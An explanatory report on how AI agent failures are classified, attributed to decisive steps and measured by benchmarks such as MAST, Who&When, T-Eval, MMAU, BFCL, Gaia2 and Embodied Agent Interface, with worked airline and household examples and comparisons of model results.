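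The label also depends on the rules of the test. The database environment ends a run at the first badly formatted reply. If it returned an error message instead, some agents would probably correct the format, and their runs would end differently. In the puzzles, agents earn credit for every key point they work out, so an agent can run out of turns and still score well.

A "complete" run is one that ended normally, but how often such a run succeeded depends on the environment. In the operating-system tasks, 75% of runs ended normally but the average success rate was only 10.8%, so about six in seven of the runs that ended normally failed. In the household tasks, 13.1% of runs ended normally and 13.0% succeeded. Almost every run that ended normally there was a success, presumably because the simulator stops once the agent reaches the goal.

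The table also pools 27 models, most of them weak. Nine completed no household tasks, while GPT-4 completed 78% but supplied only one twenty-seventh of the data. All the runs that exceeded the input limit came from two models with unusually small limits. The table therefore mostly describes how weak models failed in 2023. When strong agents fail now, they tend to finish normally with a wrong result, as they did in Artificial Analysis' office tasks, and those runs would count as complete under AgentBench's labels.

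### What kind of error it was

An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can carry on after a bad decision whose effects appear many steps later. Researchers therefore read whole trajectories and sort the errors they find, though in different ways.

One approach is to sort failed runs by the part of the agent that failed. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentErrorBench, which does this for 200 failed runs. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses a related scheme, sorting 104 failures by the stage of work at which they arose.

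MAST, a 2025 taxonomy, classifies failures in systems where several agents with separate roles pass messages to each other. It began with 150 trajectories and, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), now covers 1,642 from seven frameworks. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead examines mismatches between an agent and its environment, using 142 failed runs with a total of 3,656 turns.

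| Scheme | Sorts errors by | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| AgentErrorBench | Part of the agent | Memory, reflection, planning, action, system |
| *Exploring Autonomous Agents* | Stage of work | Planning, execution, response |
| MAST | Organisation of several agents | System design, misalignment between agents, checking of results (14 types in all) |
| *Aegis* | Contact with the environment | Failing to gather information, misusing it, running out of resources (six types in all) |

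One mistake can fit several schemes. Suppose an airline agent gets a long list of flights and books the second-cheapest instead of the cheapest. Classified by module, this could be a failure of reflection, because the agent did not review its choice. In MAST, it could be incorrect verification, and in *Aegis*, an error in processing a tool's output. Each label suggests a different repair: prompt the agent to review its work, add a second agent to check it, or have the search tool sort flights by price. A researcher's choice of scheme partly reflects what they hope to fix.

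Song and colleagues argue that one label for a whole task is too coarse. "Incorrect information retrieval", for example, could mean that the agent misread a reply, skipped a lookup or misunderstood the request. They divide each task into subtasks and label the first one the agent failed and did not correct. To move a passenger to the cheapest flight, the agent has to retrieve the customer's profile, find the reservation, find the cheapest alternative, judge whether the rules allow the change, and make the change. Because the last two are separate subtasks, a reader can tell whether the agent misunderstood the rules or made the change incorrectly.

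They then changed only the environments, for example by having tools do the ranking and report state changes more clearly. Success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average, on tasks they had not used to develop the changes. This is stronger evidence than the labels alone that the environments contributed to the failures, but it does not confirm the label on any one run.

Annotators agree most on broad questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people judged whether the agent or a defect in the task caused failures on a software benchmark, and they agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.929). The best automated judge, which could run code to investigate, reached 0.833. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. For more specific causes, *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language-model judges could disagree even when given identical inputs.

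*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's language-model annotator matched experts with 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77. κ measures how much of the gap between chance agreement and 100% the annotator closes, so if both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 74%. That makes the 94% less impressive than it looks. Chance agreement is high when most types of error are absent from most runs.

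Even an accurate label may not identify the cause of a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect verification appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. A developer who read only the failed runs would probably overestimate how much harm incorrect verification did. Comparing failed and successful runs is more informative, but hard tasks could lead to both incorrect verification and failure without one causing the other.

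### The decisive error

To get closer to a cause, researchers define the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a counterfactual definition, because it depends on what would have happened if one thing had been different. For a run that failed,

decisive step = the smallest t for which the run would succeed if step t were corrected and the agent continued from there

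Suppose a customer wants the cheapest Thursday flight that lands before 3 pm. One flight costs $90 and lands at 4 pm, and another costs $120 and lands at 2 pm.

| Step | What the agent does | Would correcting it save the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the reservation | There is no error to correct |
| 2 | Searches for flights that leave before 3 pm instead of flights that land before then | Yes, the 90-dollar flight would not appear |
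| 3 | Picks the 90-dollar flight, although the results show when it lands | Yes, the agent would pick the 120-dollar flight |
| 4 | Asks the customer to confirm but leaves out the landing time | Yes, if the customer notices and objects |
| 5 | Books the flight that the customer confirmed | There is no new error to correct |

Steps 2, 3 and 4 all qualify, but step 2 counts as the cause under the definition because it came first. The failure therefore looks like one of tool use, since the agent set the wrong search filter. But step 3 was a failure of comprehension, and an agent that set the filter correctly could still ignore landing times on the next task. Choosing the earliest step is a convention that gives a single answer but does not show which weakness matters most.

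Some failures have no decisive error under this definition. If the agent would also have entered the wrong passenger's name regardless of what happened earlier, correcting any one of these steps would not make the run succeed.

Chance complicates the definition further, because an agent that failed once might succeed on a second try from the same point without any correction. Suppose an evaluator restarts the run at step 3 ten times without changing anything, and the agent succeeds in four. With step 3 corrected, it succeeds in nine of ten. The correction then raises the success rate by 50 percentage points. An evaluator who tried the correction only once could not tell whether a success was due to the correction or to luck.

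Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the steps they thought led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements arose because the experts favored different methods. An expert who thought the agents should have started with a web search would fault a step that another expert found acceptable. However, the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they might agree more often if asked only for the decisive one.

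### How well software finds it

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Experts labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step. The benchmark came with three simple methods that use a language model to look for the error. The model can read the whole run at once, go through it step by step until it finds the error, or repeatedly narrow the run to the half that contains it.

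*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added a method that maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, lists suspicious steps, and traces where their errors came from and what they affected. A model then chooses among the suspicious steps. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, and another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16. At step 19, the system answered that the lists shared five films, but the correct number was six. The ranking retrieved at step 12 was right, but the second agent had overlooked the film in tenth place and counted the one below it instead. DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the experts had.

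The study also used Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with planted errors. These are the results when the model GLM-5.2 did the judging:

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within one step | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step | Pro: type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 67.4% | 69.7% | 28.0% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 66.3% | 69.0% | 27.7% |
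| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.7% | 64.3% | 25.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 85.4% | 80.3% | 41.0% |

Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step that did. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

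DeFA's advantage is largest when only the exact step counts. The judge that read the whole run at once missed the labelled step by one in another 29% of runs. When any answer within three steps of the label counted as correct, that judge was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, reading the whole run at once did better than DeFA, at 72.8% against 69.0%. This simplest method may be good enough for a developer who will read a few steps on either side anyway, but software that repairs an agent automatically needs the exact step.

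The choice of benchmark mattered even more than the choice of method. Reading the whole run at once found the exact step in 17.9% of *Who&When* runs and 69.7% of *Who&When Pro* runs. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, so the location of the error is known. A natural failure may contain several errors, and other experts may dispute its label. Inserted errors may also be easier to notice. The 80.3% is therefore probably too high for natural failures.

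The weakest result is for identifying the type of error. On Pro, DeFA found the exact step in about four out of five runs but named the right type of error in only two out of five. Working out which capability an agent lacks requires knowing the type of error as well as its location.

In and colleagues argue that language models are better at tracing failures than earlier benchmarks suggested, because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. In their own test, models ranked the likely steps far better than chance. Accepting only one answer probably marks some good judgements as wrong, but it cannot explain all of the low scores. Deng and colleagues used the same model and the same labels, and raised exact-step accuracy from 17.9% to 52.7% by changing the method. Training also helps, as *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained for the task beat much larger general models on Who&When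 by up to 18.18%.

### Running the counterfactual

The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but DeFA's judge only infers this from the record. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a finished run cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the environment to its state partway through the run, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the agent continue. The evaluator then compares the result with continuations in which nothing was changed.

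DoVer tests possible causes of a failure by editing a plan or message at a saved point and resuming the run. An oracle intervention applies a similar idea to many tasks, replacing one part of the agent's work with a correct answer. But editing the history does not undo the agent's actions. If the agent has already cancelled a flight, correcting a message does not restore the booking, so the evaluator has to restart from before the cancellation to measure the correction's full effect. This is possible with a simulated database but usually not with a live website or a real customer.

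A run restored from a saved state may also behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position of the random number generator, so the copies had different tool failures from the original. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

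Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Its practical importance is less clear, because the final grade was the same in every case and a fixed script, rather than a language model, chose the actions.

### Successes that rest on luck

Successful runs can hide problems too. Kapoor and colleagues found some by searching logs. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs that passed the tests on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with eight models in the same harness. It classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a passing fix through a disorderly process, for example by undoing its own progress or repeating failed attempts.

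To judge the process, Sahoo and colleagues merged several passing runs of each task into a map of routes that work. They labelled each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping, and scored a run on how well it matched the map and how orderly its work was. A passing run with fewer than 47 points out of 100 counts as a Lucky Pass. There were 122 of them:

| Type | Runs | What happened |
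|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent tried again and again until something worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | The agent fixed part of the problem and the tests missed the rest |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a quick fix and did not check it |
| Valid alternative | 15 | The agent took an unusual route that works |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wandered for a long time before it finished |

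The incomplete fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passing runs, are mainly a grading problem, because better tests would have failed them. Brute force may be acceptable when attempts use few resources and can be undone, but not when each one changes a customer's booking. The 15 valid alternatives do not seem lucky, and leaving them out lowers the share of Lucky Passes from 10.7% to 9.4%.

The share of passing runs that were Lucky also varies by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, but 18.7% of those passes were Lucky, and it was especially prone to making quick fixes without checking them. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, but in some cases a capable model may have seen no need to check an easy fix. The score penalises a missing check either way.

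The score does not show that a Lucky Pass was due to luck. The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, where it was the point on a related score that best separated passing runs from failing ones. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a passing run that looks like a failing one. Whether luck was involved depends on how often the agent would pass the same task again. An evaluator could test this by rerunning each agent on the tasks it had passed and comparing the pass rates after Lucky Passes with those after orderly ones. The evaluator would have to make the comparison within each task, because ten of the 47 tasks account for 63.1% of the Lucky Passes.

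## Separate tests of comprehension, planning and tool use

Finding the step where a run failed often doesn't show which capability the agent lacked. Deng and colleagues' method, for example, identified the right type of error in only about two runs out of five. Researchers can also test capabilities directly, either by testing a single step and supplying correct versions of all the others, or by running whole tasks and sorting them by the capability each one demands most.

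Few benchmarks test comprehension, planning and tool use separately. *MMAU* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares five earlier benchmarks and finds that only AgentBoard and PlanBench, a set of planning problems, measure any capability separately from the rest. None of the five isolates comprehension. The comparison omits T-Eval, which had appeared seven months earlier and isolates six abilities.

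### T-Eval: one step at a time

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides tool use into planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding, instruction following and review. If a user asks what the weather was a month ago, for example, the model has to plan to look up today's date before it queries a weather tool. At each step, it works out what to do next, picks a tool, fills in the parameters, writes the request in the required format and judges whether the reply was good enough.

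To collect full solutions, the researchers had GPT-3.5 work through 1,500 queries as planner, executor and reviewer in turn. People checked the results and kept 553. The researchers then split these solutions into 23,305 test cases. *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) reports an average of 5.8 tool calls per query.

| Test | What the model receives | What it produces | What earns credit |
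|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Query and tool list | The whole sequence of calls | Steps that match the reference, in order |
| Reason | Query, tool list and correct solution so far | The next thought | Similarity to the reference thought |
| Retrieve | The same | The next tool | The same tool as the reference |
| Understand | Query and tool list | Parameters for the next call | Similarity to the reference parameters |
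| Instruct | A thought that names the tool and parameters | A formatted request | Correct tool name and values |
| Review | A thought and the tool's reply | One of five verdicts, such as "success" or "input error" | The correct verdict |

A model that chooses the wrong tool at step 2 still receives the correct history at step 3, so its early mistakes can't lower its later scores. The tools' replies are recorded, so a broken online service can't lower the scores either.

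Five of the tests come in an easy version, which accepts plain text, and a hard one, which requires the structured format JSON and grades more strictly. These are scores from 2023, with plain text first:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Qwen-72B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 96.7 / 95.9 | 94.1 / 99.1 | 27.8 / 98.3 | 59.7 / 63.6 |
| Plan | 88.9 / 86.7 | 86.6 / 86.6 | 85.1 / 73.4 | 77.2 / 64.9 |
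| Reason | 65.6 / 65.1 | 65.2 / 70.3 | 63.5 / 55.4 | 63.0 / 15.3 |
| Retrieve | 91.3 / 86.6 | 98.3 / 86.2 | 76.8 / 65.0 | 92.6 / 11.0 |
| Understand | 83.2 / 88.3 | 82.9 / 88.1 | 84.5 / 66.1 | 79.8 / 18.1 |
| Review | 94.5 | 75.6 | 80.3 | 63.2 |

The review test separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5 far better than any other test. The reasoning test hardly separated the models in plain text, where even Mistral-7B came within three points of GPT-4. A good thought can be worded in many ways, so scoring answers by their similarity to one reference sentence probably limits how high any model can score.

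On T-Eval, Mistral-7B picked the right tool 92.6% of the time in plain text and 11.0% in JSON. Its ability to choose a tool can't have changed that much, so the JSON score mostly measures whether the model can produce the format. T-Eval removes the effect of earlier steps, but every answer still depends on formatting. GPT-3.5 also beat GPT-4 in plain-text tool retrieval, possibly because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference solutions.

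Small models have since learned the format. In *ToLeaP* (2025), Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored about 99 on both versions of the instruction test, but only 62 on retrieval and 51 on understanding in JSON. Scores from the two papers may not be directly comparable, because Llama-2-7B got the same instruction scores in both but scored 36.8 on plain-text understanding in one and 11.2 in the other.

### MMAU: changing one part of the work

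MMAU has 3,220 prompts and covers mathematics, programming and data science as well as tool use. Yin and colleagues split a problem between two models. The first writes a high-level plan that doesn't reveal the answer, and the second uses that plan to solve the problem. To isolate planning, the researchers change the planner and keep the same solver, so any difference in results comes from the plans. To isolate problem-solving, they keep the planner and change the solver.

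The researchers similarly separate writing code from understanding its output. In one version of the data science tasks, the model writes code and GPT-4 answers questions about the results. In another, the researchers run correct code and the model only answers the questions. In the tool-use tasks, the model makes each call after being given a correct history of the earlier steps, as in T-Eval.

High-quality plans raised the mathematics scores of two weak models, Command R from 8.2% to 33.3% and Llama-2-70B from 8.4% to 32.1%. Some of the benefit comes from writing any plan before starting, since GPT-4o improved from 53.4% to 61.2% with a plan it had written itself. The gains therefore don't show that poor planning caused most of the weak models' failures. The right baseline for Command R is its score with its own plan. A strong planner may also solve part of the problem in its plan, even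 if it never states the answer.

The benchmark doesn't separate planning from reasoning because it uses the same planner test for both. For 16 of the 18 models, the two scores differ by no more than about three points, and Claude 3 Haiku scores 42.09 on both. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they still have trouble separating compound capabilities.

The models of 2024 differed more in self-correction. To test it, the researchers inserted a wrong tool call or a temporary error into the history, or showed the model the error message from its own failed code. When the tool-use tasks were excluded, GPT-4o beat Mixtral-8x7B by 56 to 34 in problem-solving and by 44 to 8 in self-correction. When they were included, no model scored above 52 for self-correction.

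### Scoring a plan

To score a plan, Chen and colleagues pair its steps with those of the reference plan, using a language model that measures similarity in meaning. They then find the longest series of paired steps that come in the right order. An agent can therefore word a step differently or add a step without losing credit for the others.

*HELP* (2025), a paper on planning household tasks, checks whether a plan is identical to the reference and measures both the longest unbroken block they share and the longest sequence they share if gaps are allowed. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) instead compares a plan with every shortest plan that works and counts the correct steps before the first error.

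Suppose an airline's reference plan is to find the reservation, list Thursday's flights, check the fare rules and change the booking. The middle two steps can come in either order. The measures give these results:

| Agent's plan | Identical to reference | Longest unbroken block | Longest sequence with gaps | Correct steps at the start of any shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation, flights, rules, change | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
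| Reservation, rules, flights, change | No | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reservation, flights, change, rules | No | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Today's date, reservation, flights, rules, change | No | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The second plan is as good as the reference. The third is worse because it changes the booking before checking whether the rules allow it, yet it scores higher than the second on unbroken blocks and the same when gaps are allowed. Only the last measure ranks the second plan above the third, but it scores the fourth plan at zero because of one harmless look-up.

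Comparing a plan with every shortest solution is feasible in a small simulated world, where a program can calculate how far each state is from the goal, but not for most everyday requests. *HELP* states that exact match would equal the success rate if every action worked perfectly, but this holds only if each task has a single working plan.

### Scoring a tool call

A grader can check a tool call by parsing it or by running it. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard benchmark for tool calls. For much of the benchmark, a program parses each call into a tree (the function's name, the arguments and their values) and compares it with an answer key. This method ignores differences in formatting and argument order but enforces the correct data types, according to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026).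 Parsing is fast, and Patil and colleagues say it scales easily to thousands of functions.

BFCL also includes tasks in which the grader executes the call. *LoopTool* (2025) explains that in conversations with several turns, BFCL compares the state of the system after each turn with the correct state.

A sample prompt in the published code for OpenCompass' *T-Eval* benchmark (2023) has the model search for holiday properties with the argument place = "Berlin". Suppose the model writes "Munich" instead. The first row of the table shows the correct call for comparison.

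| Call | Parsed and compared with the key | Runs without an error | Returns the reference result | Leaves the correct state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place = "Berlin" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| place = "Munich" | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| place = "Berlin, Germany" | Fail, unless the key lists it | Pass | Pass, if the service treats the names alike | Pass |
| city = "Berlin" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

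If the agent searches for properties in Munich instead of Berlin, the request is still valid and returns real properties, so a grader that checks only for errors would accept it. Comparing states would also miss the mistake, because a search doesn't change the state. It would detect the mistake only if the agent went on to book a flat in Munich. Parsing the request detects the wrong city immediately, but can also reject "Berlin, Germany", which would probably have worked.

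Partial credit also complicates the comparison. T-Eval's instruction test scores the tool name and the parameter values, so the call for Munich could earn credit for the name. MMAU requires the function and all the parameters to match, so the same call would earn nothing.

Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory, changing situations and long sequences. The benchmark now puts more weight on these harder tasks. In version 3, about 80% of the test cases were single-turn. For version 4, EvalScope, a software package that runs the benchmark, bases 40% of the total score on agent tasks such as web search and memory, and 30% on conversations with several turns. Two sets of ordinary calls and a test of whether the model makes up calls count for 10% each.

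A high score on single calls is weak evidence that a model can complete a long task. Even at 95% accuracy per call, a model gets six independent calls in a row right only 74% of the time. T-Eval and MMAU's ordinary tool tests also give the model a correct history at every step, while a working agent has to continue from its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that errors in the history made some models less accurate on later steps, so multiplying the scores from isolated tests could still overestimate success on the whole task.

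### Gaia2: whole tasks sorted by capability

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole tasks on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Time keeps passing while the agent thinks, and messages can arrive at any moment. People wrote 800 tasks in five groups, each of which mainly tests one capability. Two more groups reuse 160 of the tasks with a change to the environment. In one, tools fail at random and irrelevant events occur. In the other, the agent must send requests to other agents that control the apps instead of using the apps directly.

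The published results cover models from 2024 and 2025. These are four of the strongest, with success rates in percent:

| Group | What the tasks strain | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Making many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| Search | Combining facts from several places | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
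| Ambiguity | Asking when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 | 8.3 |
| Adaptability | Reacting to events during the task | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 | 24.0 |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise | Coping with tool failures and distractions | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Other agents | Delegating and coordinating | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Average | | 42.1 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 |

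GPT-5 has the highest average and Claude the second highest, but Claude does better in three of the seven task groups. GPT-5's clearest lead over Claude is on ambiguity tasks. Grok-4 succeeded on 57.5% of search tasks but only 8.8% of execution tasks, a difference that its 15.7% average doesn't show.

The grader checks every action that changes something against a reference list. Agents can look things up any number of times, and the order matters only where one action depends on another, so the airline agent could check flights and fare rules in either order. On 450 runs labelled by people, the grader matched the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model alone. It can still reject a valid alternative, because the agent must use the same tools to make changes as the reference does, and use each one the same number of times. An agent that deletes a calendar entry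 and creates a new one would fail if the reference edits the old entry.

GPT-5 scored zero on time tasks mostly because it was too slow, not because it couldn't keep track of deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while models were thinking, GPT-5's score rose to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 5.2% on time and 31.9% on execution, so the extra thinking that helped it with execution tasks made it miss deadlines on time tasks.

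GPT-5 averaged 48.2% on the five main groups, so noise lowered its score by about 13 points if the 160 reused tasks are a fair sample. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking lost about nine. When the models had to work through other agents, GPT-5 lost about 30 points and Claude about eight. Slowness may explain part of GPT-5's loss here too, since the same model controls the apps, and GPT-5 scored higher on these tasks at low effort (24.6%).

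Froger and colleagues also mixed models within a team, much as MMAU changes the planner or the solver. A team of only Llama 4 Maverick agents succeeded on 8.5% of the tasks, and a team of only Claude 4 Sonnet agents on 29.3%. Two mixed teams, one using Claude only for the main agent and the other only for the agents that control the apps, scored 16.2% and 18.3%, though the paper's text and table differ on which team got which score. Both did better than the all-Llama team, so both planning and carrying out the plan had limited it.

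Froger and colleagues call the five main groups "flavors" of task because most tasks need several capabilities. For example, an agent may have to find a colleague's number and send a message before waiting three minutes for a reply. If it fails, the task's group is not enough to identify which step went wrong. The researchers considered a separate group for tasks that combine three or more capabilities, but early versions of these tasks felt unnatural and gave no clear signal.

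### CLI-Universe: rules for tagging a task

Deciding which capabilities a task strains depends partly on judgement. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to make these decisions more consistent for terminal tasks by defining 11 capabilities. Each has a three-part rule: a trigger that calls for the capability, a signature that shows it in the trajectory, and an exclusion for behaviour that only resembles it.

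The test of error recovery begins with an explicit sign of failure, such as an error message. The agent shows recovery if it reads the message and revises its plan, but not if it repeats the same action. To show decomposition, the agent has to list separate subgoals before it does anything irreversible. A vague statement of intent doesn't count.

Some rules set numerical minimums. Working memory means keeping track of at least five interdependent facts over ten or more turns. Long-horizon planning means following a coherent plan of interdependent steps for more than ten meaningful turns. Constraint satisfaction requires at least two hard constraints where meeting one makes the other harder to meet, such as limits on both running time and memory.

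These rules make tags easier to check, but the tags partly describe the agent rather than the task. An agent that completes a task without writing out its subgoals leaves no sign of decomposition, even if another agent would have needed to write them out.

A task can also have several tags, which would make scores for each tag hard to interpret. Suppose 80% of the tasks tagged for long-horizon planning also need working memory, and an agent fails every task that needs working memory. The agent can't score above 20% on long-horizon planning, even if its plans are perfect. An evaluator would have to compare tasks that have both tags with tasks that have only one.

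Hua and colleagues use the tags to create varied training tasks, not to score agents. Training on 6,000 successful runs raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 33.4%. It also raised the model's score on BFCL version 4 from 46.7 to 58.0, which suggests that some of what it learned applies to tool use more generally. The paper breaks down the gains by subject, such as data processing and security, but doesn't show which of the 11 capabilities improved.

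### Execution and checking in newer models

*CLI-Universe* compares how newer models fail on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using GPT-5.4 to read each failed run and assign it a main cause. Poor checking of the finished work was the most common cause for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accounting for 47% to 60% of each model's failures. Claude tended to make checks that were too shallow, while GPT-5.3-Codex more often skipped the check or did it wrongly. For the trained Qwen model, only 27% of failures came from poor checking, while 44% came from execution errors, such as repeating the same command. In one run it made the same kind of download request 165 times.

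The labels come from a single model, and some are doubtful. In one run that the paper presents as an execution error, the environment stopped every command after 120 seconds, and even a command to print "hello" timed out. The agent pointlessly kept asking for more time, up to 20 hours, but it may have had no way to complete the task.

The percentages can also misrepresent how the models differ, because they are shares of failures and strong models fail less often. The trained Qwen model failed about 67% of its runs, so checking errors ended about 18% of all its runs and execution errors about 29%. *CLI-Universe* lists a success rate of 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 did about as well, checking errors ended between 20% and 25% of all its runs and execution errors about 7%. On these rough figures, Opus 4.6 is much better than the Qwen model at carrying out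 the work but no better at checking it.

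## Embodied action: acting in a physical or simulated scene

Embodied action, the last of the six capabilities in Xi and colleagues' survey, brings several difficulties that are mostly absent when agents work with terminals and databases. For example, a robot hand can close exactly as instructed and still grasp nothing, whereas a terminal command either runs or returns an error.

Suppose a household robot has to fetch milk from a fridge. It needs to be at the fridge, with the door open and a hand free. The robot often has to work out these preconditions and bring them about itself. Picking up the milk changes the scene, because that hand can no longer open a cupboard. Some changes, such as spilled milk, are permanent. The robot also knows only what its cameras show, so it can't tell whether there is any milk until it opens the door.

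### From text to real robots

Test environments differ in how many of these difficulties they keep.

| Environment | What the agent receives | What it commands | What it doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text simulation | Sentences about the room | "Take mug from shelf" | See or control movement |
| Visual simulator, high-level commands | Camera images | "Pick up the mug" | Control movement |
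| Visual simulator, low-level commands | Camera images | The position, angle and grip of an arm | Cope with real hardware |
| Real robot | Camera images, sometimes touch | The same | Run the motors directly |

*ALFWorld* (2020) introduced the best-known text simulation by turning household tasks from ALFRED, a visual benchmark, into text. In an example from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent reads that the room contains an armchair and a coffee table, and has to "put a pillow in armchair". It chooses from ten skills, such as going to an object, opening it or heating it. A single command heats an object, so the agent never has to find the microwave's buttons. AgentBench's household tasks come from ALFWorld, so GPT-4's high score there is evidence that it can plan in a room described in text, not that it can control a robot.

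### One household task in four parts

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divided household decision-making into four modules and tested 18 language models on each. The tasks came from two simulators, VirtualHome (338 instructions, averaging about 9 steps) and BEHAVIOR (100 instructions, averaging about 15 steps). The models received a list of objects with their states and relations, but no images. As in T-Eval, a model handled one part of the work at a time, while existing data or software supplied the rest.

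The task of cleaning a stained fridge passes through the four modules as follows. The goal and subgoals come from the paper, while the actions and the rule for wiping are illustrations.

| Module | Input | Output | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Starting state and the instruction "clean the fridge" | A formal goal: the fridge is not stained | F1 against the correct goal |
| Subgoal decomposition | Starting state and formal goal | The cloth is soaked, the agent holds it, the agent is next to the fridge, the fridge is clean | Whether a search program can turn the subgoals into actions that run and reach the goal |
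| Action sequencing | Starting state, formal goal and the rules for each action | Go to the sink, soak the cloth, pick it up, go to the fridge, wipe it | Whether the plan runs, and whether it reaches the goal |
| Transition modelling | Starting state, goal and the names of the actions | To wipe the fridge, the agent must hold a soaked cloth and be next to the fridge. Afterwards, the fridge is not stained. | F1 against rules written by experts, and whether a planning program can find a plan with the model's rules |

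The benchmark expresses goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can state both what must be true at the end and what must happen first. For example, a goal can require all the dishes to be clean before cooking starts.

These are results from 2024 on BEHAVIOR, in percent:

| Model | Goal F1 | Subgoals reach the goal | Plan runs | Plan reaches the goal | Rules F1 | Planner finds a plan |
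|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.6 | 57 | 91 | 81 | 69.5 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.7 | 39 | 69 | 60 | 67.9 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 48 | 53 | 47 | 60.9 | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9 | 20 | 42 | 34 | 55.1 | 78 |

The first three models interpreted goals about equally well but differed widely in how often they reached them. GPT-4o's plans failed on 53 of the 100 tasks, mainly because of unmet preconditions. In 36 of those tasks, the plan left out a necessary step, such as opening a container before taking something out of it. Only six of its plans ran to the end without reaching the goal.

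Some of the models' errors in stating goals came from everyday language. For the task "serve a meal", every model's goal placed the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, as a person might describe it in conversation. On VirtualHome, the best goal score was 42.7%, partly because models listed intermediate steps as goals. If the task was to get a drink of water, for example, they might require the freezer to be open at the end.

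The two metrics for transition modelling can give very different results. On VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules had an F1 of only 34.1%, yet the planning program found a plan with them for 91.9% of the tasks. A missing precondition makes planning easier. If the rule for taking milk doesn't require the fridge door to be open, the program finds a shorter plan, but the plan fails if the door is closed. Li and colleagues warn that many of these plans may not work in the environment.

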